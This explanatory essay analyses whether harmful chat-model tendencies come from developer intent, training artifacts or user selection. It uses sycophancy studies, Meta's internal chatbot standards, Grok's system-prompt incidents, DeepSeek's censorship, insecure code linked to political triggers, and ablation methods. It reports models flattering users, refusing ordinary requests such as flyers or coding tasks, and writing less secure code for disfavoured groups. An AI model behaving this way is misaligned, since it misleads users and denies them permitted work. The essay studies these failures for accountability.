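# Why a deployed AI model behaves harmfully: developer intent, training artifact or user selection

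## What it means to say where a harmful tendency came from

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on a large language model, a neural network that a company first trains to predict text and then adjusts to hold conversations. Deployed chat models sometimes show harmful tendencies, meaning bad behavior that recurs across many conversations. A model may flatter people who need correcting, slant its answers on political questions, or encourage a user who talks about self-harm. People usually attribute such a tendency to the developer's intent, to training that produced it without anyone wanting it, or to users, through what they ask and what they reward.

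Researchers have applied nearly every available method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users who need correction. In one case, a visitor to a park without trash bins left their trash there, then asked a Reddit forum, where strangers vote on each other's conduct, whether that was wrong. The forum voted that it was. In Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026), Myra Cheng, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, describes the kind of reply that chat models gave instead, which was that leaving the trash on the branches of a tree was "perfectly reasonable" and that the user had done their best. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts of this sort, all of which the forum had judged against the writer. On average, the models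 cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

All three accounts appear in that one news story. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the reporter that developers tune models to be helpful and harmless, and that this can "accidentally" turn into people-pleasing. Cheng stressed that people build these systems deliberately and could make them less affirming. According to her research paper, the harmful feature also keeps users coming back. Users preferred the affirming model when Cheng's team let them try one. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher, as saying that AI makers are responding to a demand for flattery.

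### How a chat model is made and put to use

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard sequence of three training stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next word or word fragment well. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the manner of what came before. If questions that hint at their own answer usually get that answer in the training text, the base model will tend to answer them the same way. This tendency can arise without anyone planning it, even though someone chose the training text.

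In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model on example conversations that show the wanted answers, some written by people and some by existing models. The developer can shape behavior very directly here. A company that wants an encouraging assistant, for instance, can supply encouraging examples. The examples can also have unintended effects, since those chosen for politeness may also teach deference, and those from an older model may pass on its habits.

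Preference training then makes better-rated answers more likely. One method trains the model directly on pairs of answers to the same question, each pair marked to show which answer a judge preferred. In another, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores each one, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's own signals cover, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company also sets how much each signal counts. So the developer makes choices at this stage, but a signal may reward something its designers didn't intend, and some of the scores may come from users pressing a thumbs-up button.

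Before deciding whether to release a trained model, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of questions, asks staff to try it by hand, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic using ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Users can therefore influence which model is released even if their ratings are never used in training.

Once a model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed until the next update, but its behavior can change from one day to the next. The deployer (often the developer itself) places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the flattery in a GPT-4o update within hours by editing that prompt, while withdrawing the model took about a day. Many products also have a memory feature that adds notes about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*,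 Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a profile matched to the user directly before the question. Across 14 models, this increased inappropriate agreement, defined as agreement with claims that needed correction or qualification, by 6.97 percentage points. The profile's effect is hard to assign to one party because its contents come from the user, but the developer decided to put it there.

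The last influence is the user's own message. The same weights may produce different answers to "was this wrong?" and "please tell me this was fine."

### Three causes that overlap

*Developer intent* means that the developer either aimed at the tendency or knew of it and accepted it. For example, a company aims at flattery if it rewards flattery to keep people chatting, and accepts it if its testers notice the flattery and it launches the model anyway. Evidence that a developer accepted a tendency is often poor evidence that it aimed at it, and vice versa.

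A *training artifact* is a tendency that training produced without anyone intending it. *User selection* is the part of a tendency that comes from users, through either the user mix or user feedback. The *user mix* is who uses the model, for what, and with what prompts, and it affects how often a fixed model shows the behavior. *User feedback* is the ratings, choices and usage figures that the developer uses in training or launch decisions, and it affects the model itself or which model people get. If very different people replaced all the current users, the effect of the old user mix would end immediately, but the effect of the old users' feedback on the weights would last until somebody retrained the model.

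The categories overlap because user feedback can only act through something the developer does. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of the alternatives. A developer that trains on such ratings may unintentionally produce a sycophantic model, whose sycophancy is both a product of user feedback and a training artifact. If the developer later measures the sycophancy, sees that usage is up, and leaves it alone, it has accepted the tendency. Developer intent then applies too, in the weaker sense, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

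In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the commentator Sean Goedecke quotes a social media post by Mikhail Parakhin, whom he calls an AI insider, about the launch of a memory feature that let users see their own profiles. (A dark pattern is a design that tricks users into things they would rather not do.) Parakhin recalled that users were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as a note about narcissistic tendencies, and gave this as the reason for a round of heavily sycophantic preference training. One social media post is weak evidence about what any company did. But if the story is right, users objected, a developer deliberately responded, and training made the model more sycophantic. It would be odd to insist that only one of these was the real cause. Some of Goedecke's readers did want to pick one, and called sycophancy emergent and therefore unintentional. Goedecke replied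 that it was largely deliberate, and that a dark pattern can be accidental anyway.

The label chosen for the source of a harmful tendency affects who appears to be at fault. Yang and colleagues object to the common explanation that human preferences made models sycophantic, partly because it draws attention to users and away from the developer's decisions about data. The word "preferences" also tends to hide the fact that many of the people whose judgments go into preference training are hired raters whom the developer chose and instructed. Their ratings belong with the developer's data choices, and only ratings from actual users count as user feedback.

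The AI Risk Repository, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them by entity (human, AI or other), by intent, and by timing before or after deployment. A risk is intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. These categories are sensible for cataloguing risks but too coarse for attributing them, since developers and users are both "human", and a side effect that a company foresaw and tolerated counts as intentional, just like one it worked to produce. The distinction between before and after deployment also becomes unclear when ratings of one deployed model help to train the next.

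### Compared with what?

To say that something caused a tendency is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form: "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred." Philosophers doubt that any simple version of this is adequate, and one standard difficulty applies directly to AI training. In the same encyclopedia's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), a terminally ill patient dies of an accidental morphine overdose. The morphine caused the death, even though the disease would have killed the patient anyway. Similarly, users' ratings might teach a model to flatter when the developer would otherwise have relied on hired raters with the same taste for flattery. The model would have learned to flatter even without the users' ratings, but it would be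 a mistake to conclude that those ratings played no part in causing the flattery.

The same encyclopedia entry discusses a view on which causal claims have four parts: "c, rather than c\*, caused e, rather than e\*". Spelling out all four is useful in arguments about AI. For example, one could compare the reply about the trash in the tree with the same model's reply under a different system prompt, its reply before preference training, or its reply to a user who described the incident without asking for comfort. One could also compare it with what would have happened if the company had tested for flattery and held the model back. Each comparison can support a true statement about what made the difference, so two people who seem to disagree about the cause may just have different comparisons in mind.

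The effect must be defined as carefully as the cause. "Sycophancy" covers several behaviors that may have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every model that had gone through later training. Explaining a tendency also differs from explaining a single reply. Experiments on thousands of prompts can establish that some factor makes harmful replies more frequent, but they may not show whether a particular person would have received a particular reply without it.

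Many disputes also confuse why a tendency exists with why it increased. Yang and colleagues tested checkpoints (saved copies) of three open models after each stage of training. On every benchmark, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the same model after preference training, so most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. But in one of the models, OLMo 3, agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 79.6% after SFT to 93.5% in the final release, and only the later stages can account for that 13.9-point rise. People who attribute OLMo 3's sycophancy to the early stages and people who attribute it to the later stages are therefore both right, because they are answering different questions.

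Companies mostly investigate increases in harmful behavior, because users notice them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that sycophancy was a problem across the industry well before OpenAI's April 2025 update and continued after the company withdrew it. Restoring the previous version of a model can reverse an increase, but it doesn't reduce the harmful behavior that version already had.

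### When causes combine

An invented example shows why the contributions of model and users may not add up. A company replaces its old model with a new one. At about the same time its public changes, from ordinary users to people who come mainly for reassurance. Suppose someone has measured how often each model gives harmful replies to each group:

| | Ordinary users | Reassurance-seeking users |
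|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 2% | 12% |

The company's rate of harmful replies rises 11 percentage points, from 1% to 12%. Changing only the model would have added 1 point, and so would changing only the users. The other 9 points appear only when both change (12 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 9). The epidemiology paper *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) cites a definition of synergism as the existence of cases "in which both risk factors are needed for the effect". If neither change ever prevents a harmful reply, at least 9 in every 100 conversations need both changes to produce one.

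The four measurements do not determine how to divide the 9 points between the model and the users. If the model changes first, its change adds 1 point and the change in users adds 10; the opposite order swaps these figures. Averaging the two orders gives 5.5 points each, but the measurements do not favor that rule over any other. Asking how much of the rise would vanish without one of the causes does not separate them either. Restoring the old model would lower the rate from 12% to 2%, undoing 10 of the 11 points, or 91% of the rise, and restoring the old users would do the same.

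In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 paper), the geneticist Richard Lewontin separated two tasks that people confuse: choosing between alternative causes, and taking apart causes that work together. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their shares by counting the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out their shares by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Some questions about chat models are of the first kind, such as whether the system prompt contained an instruction to flatter. Asking whether the model or its users caused a harmful tendency is usually a question of the second kind, because the two produce the behavior together.

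Lewontin mainly criticized the statistical practice of dividing variation between genes and environment. He showed that the apparent importance of each depends on how the other is distributed in the population. In the example, the apparent effect of the new model likewise depends on the mix of users. If reassurance-seekers make up a tenth of users, the new model raises the overall rate from 1.1% to 3%. If they make up half, the same update raises it from 1.5% to 7%. A company that tried the update only on ordinary users would have seen a rise of one percentage point. The table gives the outcome for each combination of model and user group, so a company can use it to work out what would happen if it withdrew the model or sent reassurance-seekers to a different one. Any percentage of blame summarizes the table and leaves out these separate outcomes.

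### Cause and responsibility

In the table, the shift in users contributed exactly as much as the new model, but that doesn't make the users half to blame. Responsibility depends on knowledge, control and duty, which a causal estimate doesn't measure. People who want reassurance have done nothing wrong by asking for it, and they can't see the four numbers. The company can measure them, could have foreseen that these people would use the model, and is the only party able to change it.

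Lawyers similarly separate causing a harm from being responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes the conditions that in fact contributed to a harm from the grounds for limiting responsibility, which lawyers call proximate cause. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, under which the law does not impose liability "for all harm factually caused" by wrongful conduct. The Restatement calls the second step "scope of liability" instead, because the issue is whether to hold the defendant responsible. Not everyone accepts this division. *Proximate Cause Explained*, a law review essay, describes an old dispute between formalists, who take proximate cause to be an objective matter of ordinary causation, and realists, who think it is really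 a judgment about responsibility. If the realists are right, no experiment on a model could settle that part of a lawsuit.

A developer can also be responsible for harmful behavior it did not intend. Even if it never wanted its model to flatter users, it may still have had a duty to them to test for flattery. Georgetown Law's brief describes sycophancy as the product of many interacting components, with no single "feature" or button that turns it on or off, and then asks what OpenAI knew about the risk before the release and who authorized it. Those questions remain open regardless of how the causes combined, and most of the relevant evidence is in a company's documents and decisions.

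## Documents and decisions as evidence of intent

A company's records can show what its staff wanted from a model, what they knew about it, and when. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, ranks four guilty states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Blameless ignorance comes below all of them. The scale also works for AI developers, as long as we apply it to one tendency at a time. For a model that flatters its users, it looks like this:

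| Degree | State of mind | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Staff wanted the flattery | A behavior specification, rater guideline or reward definition that asks for it; a memo proposing it as a way to keep users |
| Knowledge | Staff didn't want it, but were practically certain the model would flatter | Test results showing the flattery, and a later launch memo approving the same model |
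| Recklessness | Staff knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | A tester's warning that managers read and ignored |
| Negligence | Staff missed a risk that a careful developer would have noticed | A launch checklist with no test for flattery, despite earlier complaints |
| Blameless ignorance | Even careful staff could not have foreseen it | Suitable tests that found nothing |

Only purpose and knowledge count as developer intent. If training produced the flattery and the developer was merely reckless or negligent, the flattery is a training artifact, even if the developer is to blame for it. In practice, knowledge and recklessness are hard to tell apart because testers rarely report problems with certainty. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 GPT-4o update was slightly off, which gave OpenAI a warning but hardly amounts to knowledge that the model was sycophantic.

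These records also differ in what they can prove. Raters and engineers use rater guidelines and reward definitions during training, so a line in one of them may cause the behavior as well as show what somebody wanted. A launch memo shows only what managers knew on a certain date. Whistleblowers can supply what nobody wrote down, such as who cancelled a test, but an employee may know only one team's reasons. Their testimony is strongest when it leads to a dated document. Even a reward definition can mislead, because a company that rewards thumbs-up ratings evidently wants approval but may not have expected this to bring flattery. Another record is needed to show that it did.

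### What a published specification can show

A behavior specification, or model spec, is a developer's description of how its models should act. Developers around the world have begun to publish these with little independent guidance on how to write them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says one reason is to let outsiders judge whether a model's behavior is "a bug or a feature". The Spec tells models to avoid sycophancy, so sycophancy in an OpenAI model would count as a bug by this standard.

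This inference is weak if nothing connects the document to the training. A company that privately wanted its model to flatter users would still have good reason to publish a rule against flattery, since doing so is easy and looks good. A model may also break a rule that its developer sincerely meant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges in its October 2025 version that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of its models, so training may not have caught up. Training may also accidentally teach the wrong thing, leave some situations uncovered, or generalize in ways that nobody intended. The Spec alone is therefore not enough to determine why a model broke a rule.

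When a model's behavior conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either one. If it rewrites the rule to fit the model, the revised Spec presents as intended a behavior that nobody originally aimed for. Anyone using the Spec as evidence of intent should therefore look at the version in force when OpenAI trained and launched the model.

A specification is better evidence of intent when the developer tests its models against it. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, and published compliance results for its models over time. A company that tests its models against its rules and fixes the failures probably means those rules. But if staff see a model fail the sycophancy scenarios and release it anyway, the results become evidence that they knew about the problem. Even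 an untested rule is some evidence against the company, because a developer that forbids flattery has obviously thought of it and will struggle to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty, and argues that smarter models need judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules, kept the position that a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and repeated its admission that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

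The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Difficult cases are also where outsiders most need help telling unintended behavior from intended behavior. The new text warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and equally against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user asks for encouragement about a doubtful business plan and the model gives it with one mild reservation, two careful readers of the Spec could disagree about whether that response is a fault.

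In the Spec, OpenAI commits not to optimize answers for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit users. A model's flattering replies can't show whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because careless training and deliberate optimization could produce the same model. An internal memo recommending flattery as a way to lengthen conversations would show that the company had broken it.

### Meta's internal guidelines

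Internal rules are usually better evidence of intent than public ones, because they aren't meant to impress outsiders. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described one such document in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a ...". They prohibited calling a child under 13 sexually desirable.

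Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit sexualized role play between adults and minors. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. But an advocate quoted by the news site Common Dreams argued that explicit permission is "not an oversight" and shows that the system was designed to normalize such conversations. A letter to Meta from Senator Edward J. Markey's office treated the company's failure to revise the rules before the Reuters report as evidence that it has no regard for child safety.

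The document is strong evidence that people at Meta knew chatbots might say these things and accepted it. Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved it, including the chief ethicist, and someone had thought about the subject carefully enough to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable descriptions of a child. The document is much weaker evidence that Meta wanted chatbots to say these things. It included a caution that the standards don't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs, and Horwitz did not report any instruction to encourage flirting with children. Some signatories may also not have read every example in the 200 pages. If Stone is right that Meta's policies prohibited what the standards allowed, it matters a great deal which text the contractors used to judge answers.

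Standards can also permit a behavior without causing it. A model can learn to flirt from its pre-training text, and in that case the standards would explain only why nobody trained it to stop.

Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about. Keeping a rule after a reporter has asked about it is stronger evidence that the company accepts the rule than its presence in a long document, because the company can no longer have overlooked it.

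### Grok and whose intent counts

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on the social network X, including a question about a baseball player's earnings, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed code review and violated internal policy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

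If this account is correct, the model was following an instruction that somebody wrote on purpose, so the replies were not a training artifact. It is unclear whether that purpose was xAI's, and the company didn't name the person. Musk had publicly promoted the same claim about South Africa, which made many people suspicious, but this shows at most that he had a motive, not that he ordered the change.

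I think whether an employee's action shows the company's intent depends on what authority the person had and what the people in charge did once they knew. Counting everything an employee does with the company's tools would make a saboteur's wishes the company's, while counting only what passes formal review would let an executive avoid any finding of intent by skipping the review. An instruction from the chief executive expresses the company's intent even if no one reviewed it, but a junior employee's instruction does so only if managers learn of it and leave it in place. xAI disowned the instruction in this case within about a day.

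That defense doesn't cover the weak controls. In February 2025, xAI had already blamed another employee's unapproved edit for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Still letting one person edit the prompt alone after that was negligent at best. The edit history and access logs would probably show who made the May change, but xAI holds them, so outsiders have only its statement. Outsiders can at least check later instructions in the published prompts, including those in use when Grok posted antisemitic replies that July.

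### Can outputs alone reveal intent?

When there are no documents, people often infer a developer's intent from whose interests its model's answers serve. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are a good test of this inference because many researchers have studied how they handle topics sensitive to the Chinese government.

Some outputs come close to proving that someone made a deliberate decision. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the DeepSeek-R1 model through the company's online interface, using 646 politically sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones. In one type of censorship, the interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Training a language model doesn't produce such a message by accident, so somebody must have built a filter. But a filter doesn't by itself reveal a political aim. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025)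 found error refusals from both DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, and they were far more frequent in Gemini's consumer interface because of its safety filters.

Refusals that the model itself writes are harder to interpret. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. With prompts in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, about 60%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers in about 22% of cases, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

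Chinese law is an obvious explanation for DeepSeek's refusals. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent prohibited content, and regulators audit models' answers to politically sensitive questions. If DeepSeek trained its model to refuse because of these rules, the refusals were purposeful, even if the company would have preferred not to have them.

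Pan and Xu tested two kinds of rival explanation. If censored Chinese training text caused the refusals, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If market demand or technical limitations were responsible, that gap should persist on less sensitive topics, but it was much smaller on 30 such topics. I find the second test less convincing against the training-text explanation, because censors target sensitive material, so missing text would also produce the largest gaps on sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

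*R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 had censored and gave them to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training, though using only prompts that R1 had censored guaranteed some difference.

American models provide the best reason for caution about inferring a developer's intent from its model's answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, describes a *Nature* study in which researchers trained an openly available Meta model on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers couldn't run that experiment on closed commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions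 in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. Separately, Meta's Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Neither study shows that Beijing manipulated the American companies, and it would be strange to conclude that Anthropic set out to protect Xi. Slanted text in the training data could account for the favorable answers, and overcautious safety training could account for the refusals.

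Better methods for detecting a behavior don't show whether the developer intended it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the copy fails. Their method detects both triggers that researchers planted and political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5. An auditor can use it to find which topics set off unusual behavior, but such behavior can arise, in their words, "intentionally or not".

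### DeepSeek's insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) tested whether the security of R1's code changed with whom the system prompt said the code was for. The security company's researchers used descriptions such as a financial institution, a company based in Taiwan, or an organization run by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. These details had no bearing on the coding tasks. The researchers ran 50 tasks in 121 configurations, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts to each model they tested. Another language model scored the code for security, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 replies that a person also scored.

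R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Each configuration covers only 250 replies, so the Tibet prompt produced about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 replies, chance alone would produce a rise that large in one or two of 120 comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, so the effect is probably real, but its typical size is unclear.

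In the same experiment, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so an external filter could not have caused the refusals. In its reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer, R1 sometimes noted that the group was sensitive and drew up a detailed plan for the code before refusing, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those refusals. DeepSeek probably taught the model to refuse on this subject, though it may never have meant the refusals to extend to ordinary programming.

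CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and so to do worse work when they appear. If so, the refusals reflect developer intent and the insecure code is an artifact of the same training. CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This suggests that a model can pick up the bias from another model's answers, possibly without anyone noticing it in them.

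CrowdStrike's data don't show whether anyone intended the result, and the company says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Some politicians nevertheless read the result as sabotage. Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who told Politico that it showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". A record of how DeepSeek chose its training examples on Falun Gong, Tibet and the Uyghurs would be far more informative about intent than another 30,000 prompts. Before CrowdStrike published its findings in November 2025, DeepSeek could plausibly have been unaware of the insecure code. If it has since released a model with the same flaw without testing for it, ignorance is a much weaker excuse.

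## Removing instructions or internal features

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's model without seeing any company records, by adding a phrase to the system prompt and counting vulnerable programs. Engineers can also do the reverse, in what is called an ablation, by removing one component from a working system and measuring how the behavior changes. The component may be a line of the system prompt, a memory feature, or a pattern of activity inside the network. It may also be a batch of training data, but removing that means training the model again. The ablation effect is the rate of the behavior in the full system minus its rate without the component. If a chatbot flatters users in 32% of its replies, and in 20% after the company deletes a line of the prompt, the line's ablation effect is 12 percentage points.

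Both rates should come from repeated samples of the same prompts, because a chat model's output is partly random. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example using a prompt with three parts: the figures for a problem about how long workers take to finish a puzzle, a request to convert the units, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. The researchers removed each part in turn, sampled five answers each time, and counted how many differed from the model's usual answer of 1. All five differed when the conversion request was removed, but none did when the instruction to report a smaller number was removed, because the model had not been following it.

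Removing the problem's own figures changed only one answer in five. With nothing left to calculate, the model guessed a small number of hours, usually 1, the same answer as before. The figures had mattered to the original answer, so a small ablation effect doesn't prove that a component was unused, because something else may produce the same result once that component is removed.

### When two instructions do the same job

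System prompts often repeat themselves, which makes this problem common. Suppose a company's prompt contains two lines, "be encouraging about the user's ideas" and "keep the user happy", and someone has measured how often the model flatters users under each combination:

| Lines in the system prompt | Flattering replies |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| "Be encouraging" only | 30% |
| "Keep the user happy" only | 30% |
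| Both | 32% |

Deleting either line alone lowers the rate by 2 points, from 32% to 30%, but deleting both lowers it by 30 points, to 2%. An engineer who tested the lines one at a time would probably conclude that both were harmless and look for the cause elsewhere.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which one could add or remove the lines. Adding "be encouraging" to an empty prompt raises the rate by 28 points, while adding it after the other line raises the rate by 2. Its Shapley value is the average, 15 points, and "keep the user happy" has the same value. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes the value as a component's average marginal contribution to all the prompts that could include it. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) was an early application to prompts.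 *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) notes that the values add up to the score of the complete prompt minus the score of the reference prompt, which here is 32 − 2 = 30, whereas the two ablation effects add up to only 4.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because each extra line doubles the number of combinations. The equal split, like any division of a joint effect, is also less useful to an engineer than the four rates, which show that both lines must be removed.

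### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI paused the replies that evening and published an explanation a few days later. The company said that an update to the software around the model, at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, had accidentally added old instructions about how Grok should treat users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

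xAI said that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible, and it blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

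This is one of the few cases of a company publicly using ablation to explain a harmful tendency, but xAI gave no rates. It also didn't say whether it removed the lines one at a time or in groups, which matters because the instructions to match a post's tone and to reply like a human overlap. The update had added eleven instructions, which make 2,048 combinations, and a company with xAI's computing power could have tested them all on a set of threads.

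xAI also claimed that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in words that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. If this means only that nobody changed Grok's weights on July 7, it is plausible. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that users could still talk to Grok in its private tab after xAI froze the X account, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, noted that by all reports the private version had not gone wrong. But if xAI meant that the model's own tendencies played no part, its ablations can't support the claim, because it ran them all on Grok. To test whether the model mattered, one would keep the lines and change the model.

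Several people doubted that a few lines in a system prompt could be enough to cause Grok's behavior. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have behaved like this if given a line from Grok's published prompt that welcomed politically incorrect claims. He based this on experience, not a test, and xAI later blamed different lines. Messing, an expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and pointed out that such models initially learn from unfiltered online text. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism*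 describes a study in which another AI often began attacking Jewish people even when the first prompt hadn't mentioned them.

Research on other instructions also suggests that their effect depends on the model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, told small open models to answer as particular kinds of people and measured how much each detail of the persona shifted the answers. They then used the way training had changed these shifts in one model to predict the shifts in another. In 40 of 42 such transfers, this pattern, even after rescaling, did worse than multiplying all the second model's original shifts by one number. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found, over more than 1.4 million replies, that the effect of personas on refusals depended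 on the model. In the Grok episode, the instructions therefore most likely drew out something that training had left in the weights. Anyone with the original threads could easily check this by giving the three lines to several other models.

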